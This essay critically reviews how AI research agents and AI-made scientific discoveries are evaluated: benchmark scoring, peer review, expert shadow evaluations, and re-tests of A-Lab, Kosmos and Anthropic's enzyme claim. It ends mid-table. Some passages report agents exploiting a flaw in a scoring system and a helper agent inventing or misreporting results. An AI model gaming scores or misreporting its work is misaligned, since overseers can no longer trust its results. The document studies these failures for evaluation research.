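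An agent that picked one of the 12 analyses at random would therefore match the published number about 8% of the time without understanding why that analysis was right. Eight independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one match to 50%. In the study by Ye and colleagues, counting the best of several attempts raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 22% to 39%.

However, the 12 analyses are not equally defensible. The 2022 paper gives a parallax correction of 0.02 milliarcseconds, which is large for such distant stars. For a star with a measured parallax of 0.125 milliarcseconds, the correction reduces the calculated distance from 8 to 6.9 kiloparsecs. The agents had read the number but did not realise it mattered for this calculation until they saw its effect on the results. The six analyses without the correction look more like mistakes than reasonable alternatives, so the range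 of defensible answers may be narrower.

Readers also cannot yet check the study fully, because the preprint leaves blanks for the names of the models, their settings and the number of runs. Wang, Qi and colleagues say they did not use the published value to choose or stop the analyses, but they knew it from earlier attempts.

They also judged that 11 of 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* left open at least one choice that could affect the result. They warn that some of these gaps may come from faulty text extraction or missing supplementary material. Even so, an agent will often have to make a choice that the paper does not settle, and a sensible choice may give a different number from the published one.

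Accepting a wider range of answers would be fairer to such an agent but would also make guessing easier. Ye and colleagues ask the original researchers how much a correct answer may vary, but these limits allow only for random and numerical differences, not for different methods. In the astronomy case, a range wide enough to accept all 12 analyses would also accept a guess of "about three kiloparsecs". A better test is to ask the agent why it made each choice and how the result would have changed if it had chosen differently.

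### The published answer as the standard

Rediscovery tests score an agent against the published answer, which is sometimes wrong. As with the labels that Luo and colleagues flipped, if one published answer in ten were wrong, an agent that always found the truth would score about 90%, while a model that repeated the published answers would score 100%.

An agent can also lose marks for a result that may be correct. One FIRE-Bench task asks whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for some racial groups. Claude Code and one version of OpenHands scored zero in every attempt. Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute these scores to a missing control, saying that the agents added race labels to patient notes without removing other clues to the patient's race. But their appendix describes an agent that removed those clues, varied only the label, and found small differences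 that were not statistically significant.

That agent could use only 182 of the 500 answers it collected, so it may have missed a real effect. Yet the researchers count a conclusion of this kind as a miss in their error analysis. The reference answer they quote there is about recommendations for expensive procedures and differences in how the model perceived patients, which doesn't quite match the question.

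Wang, Bai and colleagues classified the agents' unmatched claims to estimate how often their scoring penalises good alternative findings. They found that only 4.5 to 10.9% were plausible alternatives. The true share could be higher, because they classed any claim that conflicted with the paper as "contradictory", whether the agent or the paper was right. Such claims made up 42 to 71% of the total. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), a newer benchmark built on published papers, similarly lists a design that differs from the original paper's as a type of failure.

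Even a perfect score would leave much of research untested, because someone else has already found a question worth asking and shown that it has an answer. FIRE-Bench also uses only papers whose experiments run within 24 hours on modest hardware and whose findings are clear and non-trivial. An agent that always expects a striking effect will do well on such questions, but it would often be wrong in ordinary research, where many ideas fail. Negative controls would help expose this habit. Some of Wan and Zhu's tasks go further, because the correct answer is that the agent cannot settle the question within its budget.

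Using unpublished questions, and having the researchers who answered them grade the agent's work, would remove the risk that a model has already read the answer. But people would still have chosen each question and established that an agent could answer it.

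## Expert review of open-ended research

When an agent works on an open-ended question, the evaluator has no score to compute and often no published answer to compare with, so someone has to read the work and judge it. The easiest way to arrange this is to submit the agent's papers to a scientific conference, where reviewers assess them without knowing who wrote them.

### Blind peer review

In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three manuscripts generated by The AI Scientist v2 for blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. According to Kirgis and colleagues, one scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Kirgis and colleagues classify the research as fully autonomous, though people decided which manuscripts to submit and where.

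Intology reported a more impressive acceptance, in the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. The company's system, Zochi, carried out the research, but people helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and write the rebuttal, which is the reply to reviewers' objections. A rebuttal can decide a borderline case, so the acceptance is evidence about Zochi and its human helpers together.

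The workshop result is weak evidence even with the number of submissions disclosed. The workshop appears to be the one mentioned earlier, which accepts 70% of submissions. If three papers each had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time.

An acceptance is even weaker evidence when readers don't know how many papers the developer submitted. Suppose each paper from one system has a 10% chance of acceptance and each paper from a better system has a 50% chance, independently of the others. The weaker system's chance of at least one acceptance among n papers is 1 − 0.9^n, which is 10% for one paper, 52% for seven and 88% for 20. If a developer submits one paper and it is accepted, the result favours the better system by a likelihood ratio of 5. If the developer submits 20 and reports only that one was accepted, the ratio is about 1.14, because either system would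 usually have an acceptance to report. A reader who knew about the 19 rejections would instead favour the weaker system, since the better one would hardly ever do so badly.

Some developers disclose how many papers they submitted. Undark reports that reviewers for an AI conference accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the Autoscience Institute that had varying amounts of human help. An average author submitting four papers would have at least three accepted about 3% of the time at a venue that accepts 20% of papers, and about 65% of the time at one that accepts 70%.

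Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference for AI-written research, published its submissions and reviews. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*, it received 315 papers, AI reviewers passed 80, and human reviewers then helped choose the final 48. One of the accepted papers came from Trehan and Chopra, who also disclosed their three failed attempts, which even a complete list of submissions would have left out.

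Reviewers also disagree a great deal. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another major machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, about half of the variation in scores was subjective, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

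The last two figures fit together if the conference accepts a quarter of its submissions. The disagreements then split into 12.5% of papers that only the first committee accepts and 12.5% that only the second accepts, and 12.5% is half of what each committee accepts. Two committees choosing at random would disagree on three-quarters of each other's acceptances, so reviewers do respond to something in the papers. But the second committee would also accept about one in six of the papers that the first rejected. If a developer had ten papers with that chance, at least one would get in 84% of the time. (Truly bad papers would do worse, because the rejected papers include many near misses.)

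### Grading by the authors of an unpublished paper

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a complete count of attempts and reviewers who knew the question well. They developed the shadow evaluation, in which an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer. The agent cannot look up the paper's answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

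They used two NeurIPS 2026 submissions. The first, the Personas paper, examines whether developers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second concerns TabPFN and similar models, which predict one column of a table from the others. Such a model can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from its examples. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy dropped but ignore harmless changes, without seeing the correct answers for the new data. The alarm also had to exploit something specific to this kind of model.

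Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Each agent had $3,000 in model credits, further credits for graphics chips, its own computer and full access to the web. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. The agents had five days, but both handed in drafts that their own AI reviewers had rated "weak reject", so Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth day to improve the papers. The team also repaired a fault in OpenClaw and asked the agents for a more readable rewrite.

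| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

Some of the work impressed the reviewers. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran experiments over hundreds of hours of chip time, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. Before the runs, most of the collaborators polled had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it could not fix, but this did not happen.

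### Negative results that could hardly have been positive

The TabPFN agent tried six ways of using the model's internal workings to detect a drop in accuracy. It abandoned all six within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could beat alarms that don't use the internals. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The argument is weak. If one in ten possible methods works, an agent that picks six at random will find no working method 53% of the time, even if it tests each one perfectly. The agent's tests were also underpowered, so they would often have missed a method that works. If a test detects a working method 20% of the time and passes a useless one 5% of the time, a negative result is only 1.19 times as likely for a useless method as for a working one. With a 90% chance of detection, the ratio would be 9.5.

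Another of the agent's main findings was predetermined. To make the model's predictions wrong without changing its inputs, the agent renamed the correct answers, so that class 1 became class 2 and so on. It then reported that alarms cannot detect this kind of change. But an alarm without access to the correct answers receives the same kind of data before and after the renaming, so no experiment was needed to show that it would fail.

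The agent also proposed an alarm that does not use the model's internals. It tested this mostly on changes it had created itself, where the alarm had a 0.76 chance of ranking a harmful change above a harmless one. On real changes the chance was 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The agent reported that its alarm beat two published methods, but only on the artificial changes, and it had rebuilt one of those methods from scratch although the original code was public.

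Nguyen added that, in his experience, the internal signals the agent tried do not work. The agent may therefore have been right about those six with little evidence, and an evaluator who checked only whether its conclusion matched the expert's would have given it too much credit.

The Personas agent made similar mistakes. It picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) and reported that they were largely separate. This was partly because it had chosen dissimilar traits, and the results did not extend to a larger set of ten. The agent trained the model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait by counting words from a list associated with it. David Africa, the reviewer, called the measure "potentially circular" because a model that had learned only the vocabulary would score well.

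This agent also found that training a model on a harmless style did not make it behave harmfully in other ways. Africa thought the small, hand-written training sets largely explained this, because such behaviour is hard to produce even under good conditions. The agent's own reviewer had described the result as "close to definitional". The agent did test one claim properly. It gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and dropped the claim when its method's advantage disappeared.

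### Five failure modes and a second model

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs to find out why the agents had settled for such results. They describe five failures:

- The agents misjudged what a good paper needs. Their reviewing agent mostly returned "weak reject" for drafts that the experts rejected outright.
- They did not solve problems creatively. When a reviewer criticised the design of an experiment, they usually narrowed the claim or added a caveat instead of designing a better experiment.
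- They did not backtrack far enough. The TabPFN agent had about 110 hours left when it gave up its last idea, but it never started again with a new one.
- They managed their resources badly. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* puts the spending at $1,130 and $1,235.
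- They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

These categories overlap. An agent that gives up early, hedges its negative result and stops with money left shows four of the five failures, though it may have made only one mistake. The collaborators disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to abandon an early conclusion. The instructions may also have contributed, because they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure.

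Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, to check whether OpenClaw was the problem. This agent also ran underpowered experiments and ended with a negative result, although it found a dataset with real changes. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had almost nothing left to test its best idea on a larger scale. Kirgis and colleagues count this as the same failure to manage resources, but the Opus agents had underspent. The repeat is good evidence that the weak experiments were not limited to one program or model, but poorer evidence that they had a common cause. It also did not include a graded review by the paper's authors.

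The agents' AI reviewers found many of the faults that the experts later raised. For example, the Personas agent's final self-review questioned whether a fixed list of words could measure verbosity. That reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that it may reject everything. Testing it on strong papers written by humans would show whether it can recognise good work.

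### Objections to the shadow evaluations

Two papers are a very small sample. If NeurIPS accepts a quarter of its submissions, it would reject both of two average human papers 56% of the time. The content of the reviews is much stronger evidence than the rejections, because readers can check that six failed attempts do not rule out every method. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the same failures appeared in all five of their runs, including two pilots, and they plan to test more papers and newer models. They have not yet tested Anthropic's strongest model, because the company restricts its use for AI research.

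A more serious problem is that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions. One sign of this is Africa's side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", although the agent had never seen that paper and did not have to make the same point. The graders were also co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues concede that the lack of blinding is not ideal but argue that the papers were unambiguously poor. They have released the full reviews and invited other experts to judge the work, though they are withholding one of the two agent papers until the human paper on the same question is public.

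The faults described above are specific enough that bias probably did not decide the outcome, though it would matter more for a borderline paper. An evaluator could measure the bias by asking the authors to grade a second human team's answer alongside the agent's, with both edited into the same style.

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI systems that improve themselves. According to the paper, some of the core team consider runaway self-improvement unlikely any time soon. The team recruited collaborators with other views and recorded twelve people's predictions before the runs. The median prediction was a 30% chance that an agent would receive at least a "weak accept", so the people involved did not regard failure as certain. For later studies, the team wants to include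 people who disagree with them in the core team.

Six days is also much less time than the original authors had. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the Opus agents left most of their model credits unspent and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not the number. Their answer is persuasive for these runs, but a better agent might need the extra time.

### Other studies with expert graders

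Kirgis and colleagues cite concurrent work by Ahmed and colleagues (2026), *Real science is harder than benchmarks*, in which specialised agent systems wrote full papers and experts compared each one with a human original. Experts who did not write the original, as in this study, have less reason to favour its approach, but they may know the problem less well. Because the originals were already published, an agent might also have read the answer.

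Lee and colleagues, whose integrity check most agent papers failed, avoided published answers in a different way. They gave agents follow-up questions to existing papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to confirm that they knew of no published answers. The agents could therefore have full internet access. Because agents in early trials often quit before they had finished, Lee and colleagues also set no time limit and restarted any agent that stopped, telling it to reassess its work. This should reduce the early stopping that Kirgis and colleagues saw, although restarting an agent does not improve its ideas.

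In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran the code for the first drafts of five agent projects and reproduced all the reported numbers, but four of the drafts still needed major revision. In one, the correction under test had almost nothing to correct, so the finding that it made no difference was largely predictable. In another, the agent had used one database both as the truth and as the labels for auditing it. The reviewer had to think about the design to find these faults, because the code did what the agent intended and rerunning it could not have exposed them.

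In a third project, the agent claimed that a set of numerical descriptions of its data improved its predictions. But when it scrambled those descriptions as a control, the results had changed just as much. The agent had written a rule in advance to qualify its claim if this happened, but it did not follow the rule in its abstract. After the review, it revised the claim to say that the result was not established. Agents can therefore correct a claim when a reviewer identifies the exact fault, which is easier than finding a new approach.

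### The comparison of 936 agent papers with human work

The verdict was apparently more favourable in a much larger study, the 936-agent project mentioned earlier. Thirty-five laboratories took part, and the agents discussed one another's work on the platform alphaXiv. People chose the broad topics and budgets, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. The organisers released their preprint in November 2026.

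The Russian article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the average scores, out of 10, from a blind comparison of 202 of the AI agents' papers with similar human preprints. Two AI models judged the papers.

| Criterion | Agent papers | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
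| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The novelty scores differ by only 0.4 points, but Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human group's papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Agents left to themselves mostly chose small open models and slight variations on existing benchmarks. An AI judge that gives such papers 7 out of 10 for novelty is probably using only a small part of the scale.

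The rigour scores are harder to accept because the study's own findings undermine them. According to the preprint, as quoted in Times Higher Education, when evaluation relied on the text alone, agents often overstated null findings and overlooked errors in experimental code. If the judges of rigour also worked mainly from the text, as the novelty judges did, a high score may only mean that a paper describes its controls and limitations well, which language models are good at doing. The experts in the shadow evaluations had the opposite impression, and gave both agent papers a lower score for quality than the Personas paper got for originality. That comparison involves only two papers and different agents, but it is a reason to have human experts with access to the code grade a sample of the 936.

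Near the end of the project, one laboratory started the *Journal of Agent Research*, whose AI reviewers ran the code and data as well as reading the manuscript. According to Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, checking important criticisms in this way reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%). It is unclear from Soha's article whether these were the papers' conclusions or the reviewers'. Text-only review had missed serious errors if they were the papers', and had produced false alarms if they were the reviewers'. Because all 156 cases had attracted an important criticism, the 49% is not an error rate for all 936 papers.

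The laboratories also self-reported how much humans were involved, and nobody has fully verified those reports. This matters more for deciding how much credit the agents deserve than for judging whether a paper is sound.

### What an expert can see in a paper

An expert who reads carefully can often spot a design fault if the paper describes the design honestly. Africa and Nguyen recognised hand-picked traits, a measure that favoured the method, a claim far broader than its evidence, and a supposedly new alarm that closely resembled published ones. Spotting that resemblance requires knowledge of the field that could not be gained by running the code.

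Other faults, such as unreported attempts, replaced data or code that does not match the text, are not visible in the paper itself. That is why the AI auditor described earlier did little better than guessing when it had only the paper. Comparing the paper with its code helps detect some of these faults, but *Beyond the Text* (2026), which describes a system for doing so, points out that the two can match perfectly even when the experiment rests on a bad assumption.

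An expert may correctly suspect a problem but still need the logs to establish what happened. Africa wrote that the Personas results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices". That could mean that the agent had run many analyses and kept the most flattering, a form of selective reporting that seven of eleven collaborators had predicted. But in the logs, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion, and saw them drop marketable claims in favour of negative results. They also found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misreported a result. The main agent had caught all five, so the finished papers contained no hint of them.

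Sometimes the agent's own notes are enough to reveal an exploit. *Infinity Machine* describes four incidents in which agents exploited a flaw in a scoring system. In two of them, the agents wrote about the exploit in their notebook or final message before the operator noticed anything odd in the scores.

Reading everything takes a long time, however. Kapoor and Narayanan's team spent over a hundred hours on the logs of a handful of runs. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe agents that produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas within weeks. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to review it all.

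## Re-testing announced discoveries

When a company or laboratory announces that an AI system has made a discovery, outside specialists interested in that particular claim sometimes do this slow review without being asked. How much they can settle depends on whether they have only the original data, can get new data, or can run their own experiment.

### The compounds from A-Lab

In 2023, a team led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory presented A-Lab, an automated laboratory for making inorganic solids. The team calculated which compounds should exist, robots tried to make them, and machine-learning tools analyzed the products and planned the next attempts. According to Chemistry World (2024), the team reported in *Nature* that A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted (71%) in 17 days of independent operation. It ran 21 experiments a day,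 or about six for each compound attempted.

The figure combines the claim that A-Lab made each compound with the claim that each compound was new. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, doubted both. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University led a reanalysis that concluded A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Their objection to the novelty claim concerns disorder. A crystal is a regular arrangement of positions, and in an ordered crystal each position always holds the same element. In a disordered one, two elements share some of the positions at random, like brown and white eggs in a full tray. Ordered crystals are much easier to calculate, and Palgrave and his colleagues found no disorder in any of the structures that the A-Lab team had calculated. Researchers who calculate only ordered structures can mistake an ordered version of a known disordered compound for a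 new material, and that ordered version may not exist. Palgrave said that two-thirds of the predictions were ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew to be disordered.

The other objection concerns how A-Lab identified its products. It fired X-rays at each powder and recorded the angles at which they scattered strongly, which depend on how the atoms are arranged. In Rietveld refinement, a program calculates the pattern that a proposed structure would give, then adjusts the structure's details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The program will find a best fit even for a wrong structure, so the fit is good evidence only if the obvious alternatives fit worse. Palgrave judged the automated refinements to be at the level of a complete novice and said that they had misidentified some products. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at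 Florida State University, pointed out that many of the products had identical patterns. A-Lab had swapped some elements for others within the same structure and counted each version as a new compound.

If two-thirds of the 41 compounds were already known, about 14 would remain, so the conclusion that none was new also depends on the objection about the X-ray data. Palgrave was more cautious, saying it was "likely they didn't make any discoveries".

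Ceder had replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023, before the full reanalysis appeared. He posted further data that he said confirmed that A-Lab had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a fair description of the project, but it does not defend the 71% success rate, because the refinements were evidence for the successes it counts. Even if A-Lab did make the compounds, that would not show they were new.

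Two checks could have refuted the claims before publication without another experiment. The team could have searched the databases of known compounds allowing for disorder, and fitted both the known disordered structure and the predicted structure to each X-ray pattern. Without these checks, the validation was partly circular because the prediction and the identification both left out disorder, so running A-Lab for another year would have repeated the mistake with more compounds.

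### Kosmos and its developers' check

Kosmos, a research agent released in November 2025, alternates over many cycles between reading the literature and analysing data, then writes a report. Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* summarises the check that accompanied Kosmos's release. Scientists classified 102 statements from three reports as supported or refuted, and found 81 (79.4%) supported. Collaborators also estimated that a run of 20 cycles was worth about six months of their research time, but that estimate is not evidence that the findings were true.

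Statements could clearly fail this check, since 21 did. If the statements were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from 71% to 86%, but the real uncertainty is larger because they came from only three reports. The percentage also counts a minor detail as much as a main finding. If a conclusion rests on five statements, each with an independent 79.4% chance of being right, all five will be right only 32% of the time. Errors probably cluster, which would make some conclusions more reliable than that and others less reliable.

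### Testing a gene set against random genes

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) examined three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about how cells and patients respond to radiation, testing whether the genes Kosmos picked did better than genes picked at random. This null model changes only the choice of genes, whereas a negative control would have run Kosmos itself on data without an effect.

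The first hypothesis involves p53, a protein that switches on other genes after radiation damages a cell's DNA. Kosmos proposed that the activity of a cell's DNA-repair machinery before radiation predicts how strongly p53 responds. The test had four steps:

1. For each of four types of cell grown in the laboratory, called cell lines, average the activity of the five repair genes that Kosmos named, measured before radiation. Then average the increase in nine genes that p53 controls, measured six hours after it.
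2. Rank the cell lines on both averages and calculate the rank correlation, which came to −0.40.
3. Replace the five repair genes with five genes drawn at random from the same dataset, and calculate the correlation again. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Count how many random sets gave a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.40.

The count was 75.6%, so the p-value is 0.756, and the repair genes predicted the response no better than random ones.

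The number of cell lines largely explains that figure. Four lines can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and 18 of the 24 give a correlation of 0.40 or more in one direction or the other. That is 75%, almost the same as the share of random gene sets. (Nusrat and Nusrat also quote a p-value of about 0.60 from an ordinary rank test, but that comes from an approximation that is poor for so few lines. The exact value is 0.75.)

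With four cell lines, even a perfect correlation would not have been significant at the 5% level. Only two of the 24 possible rankings are perfect, one in each direction, so an ordinary two-sided rank test cannot give a p-value below 2/24, or about 0.083. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted and count it as a false result, which is too strong, because they showed only that Kosmos had no good evidence for it. They would have needed about 14 cell lines to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.7.

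### One gene that passed and one that failed

Kosmos's second hypothesis was that two genes, OGT and CDO1, regulate how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. OGT was supposed to predict how much less active one group of genes became, and CDO1 how much more active another group became. The test used 16 cell lines, which gave it a real chance of detecting these relationships.

OGT's correlation was 0.23, and 34.1% of random genes did at least as well (p = 0.341). Nusrat and Nusrat had rebuilt the groups of genes, so different grouping might explain why Kosmos found a relationship and they did not. CDO1's correlation was 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched or exceeded (p = 0.0039). Nusrat and Nusrat describe the CDO1 result as a well-supported discovery.

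How well the evidence supports CDO1 depends on how Kosmos found the gene. Of 10,000 random genes, 39 (0.39%) correlate with the response at least as strongly as CDO1. With 16 cell lines, about 25 of 10,000 unrelated genes would correlate that strongly by chance. If Kosmos picked CDO1 from the literature and then looked at its correlation, the result is good evidence. If it searched the dataset for genes that correlate with the response, whichever gene it picked would have passed, so the false-pass probability is close to 1. Nusrat and Nusrat think the literature may have guided Kosmos, but they don't establish this. They acknowledge that they tested the hypotheses on the datasets Kosmos had already analysed.

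A better null model would include the search for the best gene, as a full negative control does. The evaluator would repeatedly shuffle the 16 response scores among the cell lines and compare CDO1 with the best gene from each shuffle rather than a typical gene. Measuring CDO1 in other breast cancer cell lines would avoid the problem.

### A signature with two verdicts

The third hypothesis was that the average activity of 12 genes in a prostate tumour predicts how soon a blood test will show the cancer returning after treatment. Nusrat and Nusrat used data on 248 patients to compare the 12 genes with 5,000 random sets of 12 genes on two statistics.

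The first was the concordance index. Among pairs of patients for whom it is clear whose cancer returned first, this is the share in which that patient had the higher score, so guessing gives 0.5. The signature reached 0.613, and only 1.66% of random sets scored at least as high (p = 0.0166). The second was the hazard ratio, the factor by which the recurrence rate rises when the score goes up by one unit. It was 2.46 (natural logarithm 0.899), and 37.38% of random sets had a logarithm at least that far from zero (p = 0.3738).

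The second result, which Nusrat and Nusrat treat as a reason for doubt, may reflect the units of the scores more than their relation to cancer. Suppose one score typically varies by a whole unit between patients and another by only a tenth of a unit. If both have a hazard ratio of 2.46 per unit, a typical difference multiplies the rate of recurrence by 2.46 for the first score and by 1.09 for the second, yet the comparison treats them as equally strong. Nusrat and Nusrat do not mention putting the scores on a common scale, so some random sets may have matched the signature only because their scores barely varied. The concordance index does not have this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

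The favourable result has weaknesses too. It counts only random sets whose high scores go with early recurrence, although a set that predicts equally well in the opposite direction would be just as useful to a doctor. It is also one of five comparisons with random genes. Multiplying each p-value by five, a simple correction for the number of tests, gives 0.02 for CDO1 but 0.083 for the signature. The paper is also inconsistent about the signature, since the abstract states that it does not capture a prognostic signal, while the results section describes a genuine one.

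Comparing the signature with random genes was still worthwhile. Many sets of genes predict how a cancer will develop, because many genes reflect how fast its cells are dividing. An ordinary test gives the signature's hazard ratio a p-value of 0.007, which would look convincing in a report, but it tests only whether the signature predicts anything. A researcher needs the comparison with random genes to find out whether these 12 predict better than others would.

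Random sets are an imperfect standard because the test assumes that genes are exchangeable, meaning that any gene could stand in for any other. The activity of genes that work together rises and falls together, so averaging preserves their shared variation, while differences among unrelated genes partly cancel out. If each pair in a set of five genes has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is three times that of five unrelated genes. A set of genes from one biological process may therefore stand out from random sets even if that process isn't the one Kosmos proposed. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest null models that preserve more of the genes' properties, such as how active they are and how many other genes they interact with.

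### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to the company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), its scientists gave only high-level direction. They were interested in reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that they asked Claude to look for "interesting new examples", and that 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20.

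One of the 20 became the discovery. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* describes how an agent loaded the DNA next to the genes for an unusual group of reverse transcriptases and read it as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. The agent noted that it could see a repeating pattern by eye, then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and compared them with known systems. The agents' instructions were to look for unknown partner genes and did not mention repeats. Anthropic named the system ART. It consists of the reverse transcriptase, a neighbouring gene of unknown function and 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats, which resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

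According to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*, a 2021 paper had already described such an enzyme in one virus, along with the stretch of DNA beside it. Anthropic claims novelty for the repeats, the partner gene and the idea that the three parts form one system.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed even that. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports his account that he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, using the same published experiment that Anthropic later relied on. He said he had worked with Claude for three years and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper on the enzymes. He worried that this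 material had helped train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not trained on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

### What would show that the agent made the discovery

Mestre's dated drafts could show that his group found the system first, but not that Claude learned of it from him. Mestre told CNN that the two findings are essentially the same, but the repeats are in the DNA, so two groups that examined the same region independently should both find them. A shared mistake, such as putting the start of a repeat in the same wrong place, would be much better evidence of copying. The use of the same 2022 experiment suggests copying only if there were several others to choose from.

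The agents' logs are Anthropic's best evidence. In Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues cite them as evidence that Claude recognised the system by reading the DNA directly. They also trace this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. If the logs are complete, it is unlikely that a person pointed the agent to the repeats. But the logs do not record what the model learned in training, and a model that had read Mestre's drafts would presumably have the same internal signals.

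Several tests could separate the two explanations:

- An outside auditor could search the training data for distinctive sentences from Mestre's drafts. Finding them would refute Anthropic's denial. Not finding them would largely clear the company, provided that the auditor saw all the data.
- Someone could ask the model what lies next to the enzyme's gene without showing it any DNA. A correct description of the repeats would be strong evidence of leakage, because the 2021 paper had not recognised them. A wrong answer would be weaker evidence against it, since the sight of the sequence might bring back something that the question alone does not.
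- An evaluator could delete the repeats from the ART viruses, plant similar ones next to ordinary reverse transcriptases, and run the whole search again. An agent that relied on memory might report repeats that were no longer there. An agent that found the planted ones would have shown that it can make this kind of discovery without help.

Repeating the search on the unaltered database would also be useful, because one success does not show how often 950 agents would notice ART. None of these tests would settle how to divide the credit between the scientists and the agents. Anthropic's scientists chose the family of enzymes and suggested looking at neighbouring genes, and according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, people did all the laboratory experiments.

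The public evidence gives little reason to think that Claude used Mestre's drafts, since it is possible to notice a repeating string of letters without having read about it. But outsiders have to rely on what Anthropic says about the training data, and the company has a strong stake in the answer.

### What the laboratory has confirmed so far

Whether ART does anything is a separate question from who found it. Anthropic first turned to the 2022 experiment, in which other researchers had recorded the RNA that one of the viruses produced while infecting bacteria. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that the repeats produced many small RNA molecules. SMARTmania adds that, 15 minutes after infection, these molecules made up as much as 8% of the RNA copied from the virus's DNA. Predicting that the repeats would produce RNA was risky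 even though the data were old, because the virus might have made none from them.

Anthropic's scientists then put the repeats into the bacterium *E. coli* and again found small RNA molecules. This shows that the rest of the virus is not needed to produce them. The result would be more convincing with a control showing that a scrambled version of the repeats produces no such molecules, because bacteria sometimes make RNA from foreign DNA that has no function.

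Neither result shows that the enzyme is active or that it uses the RNA, so the suggestion that ART might edit genes is still a guess. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding preliminary when he mentioned it to the UN Security Council.

### Reanalysis, new data and new experiments

Kosmos called CDO1 a regulator, which means that changing the gene's activity should change the cell's response. A correlation can't establish this, even if it is stronger than the correlations for any number of random genes. Similarly, the RNA from ART might be unrelated to the enzyme next to it. For three of the claims, the table gives a result of each kind that would count heavily against the claim.

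| Claim | In the existing data | In new data | In a new experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
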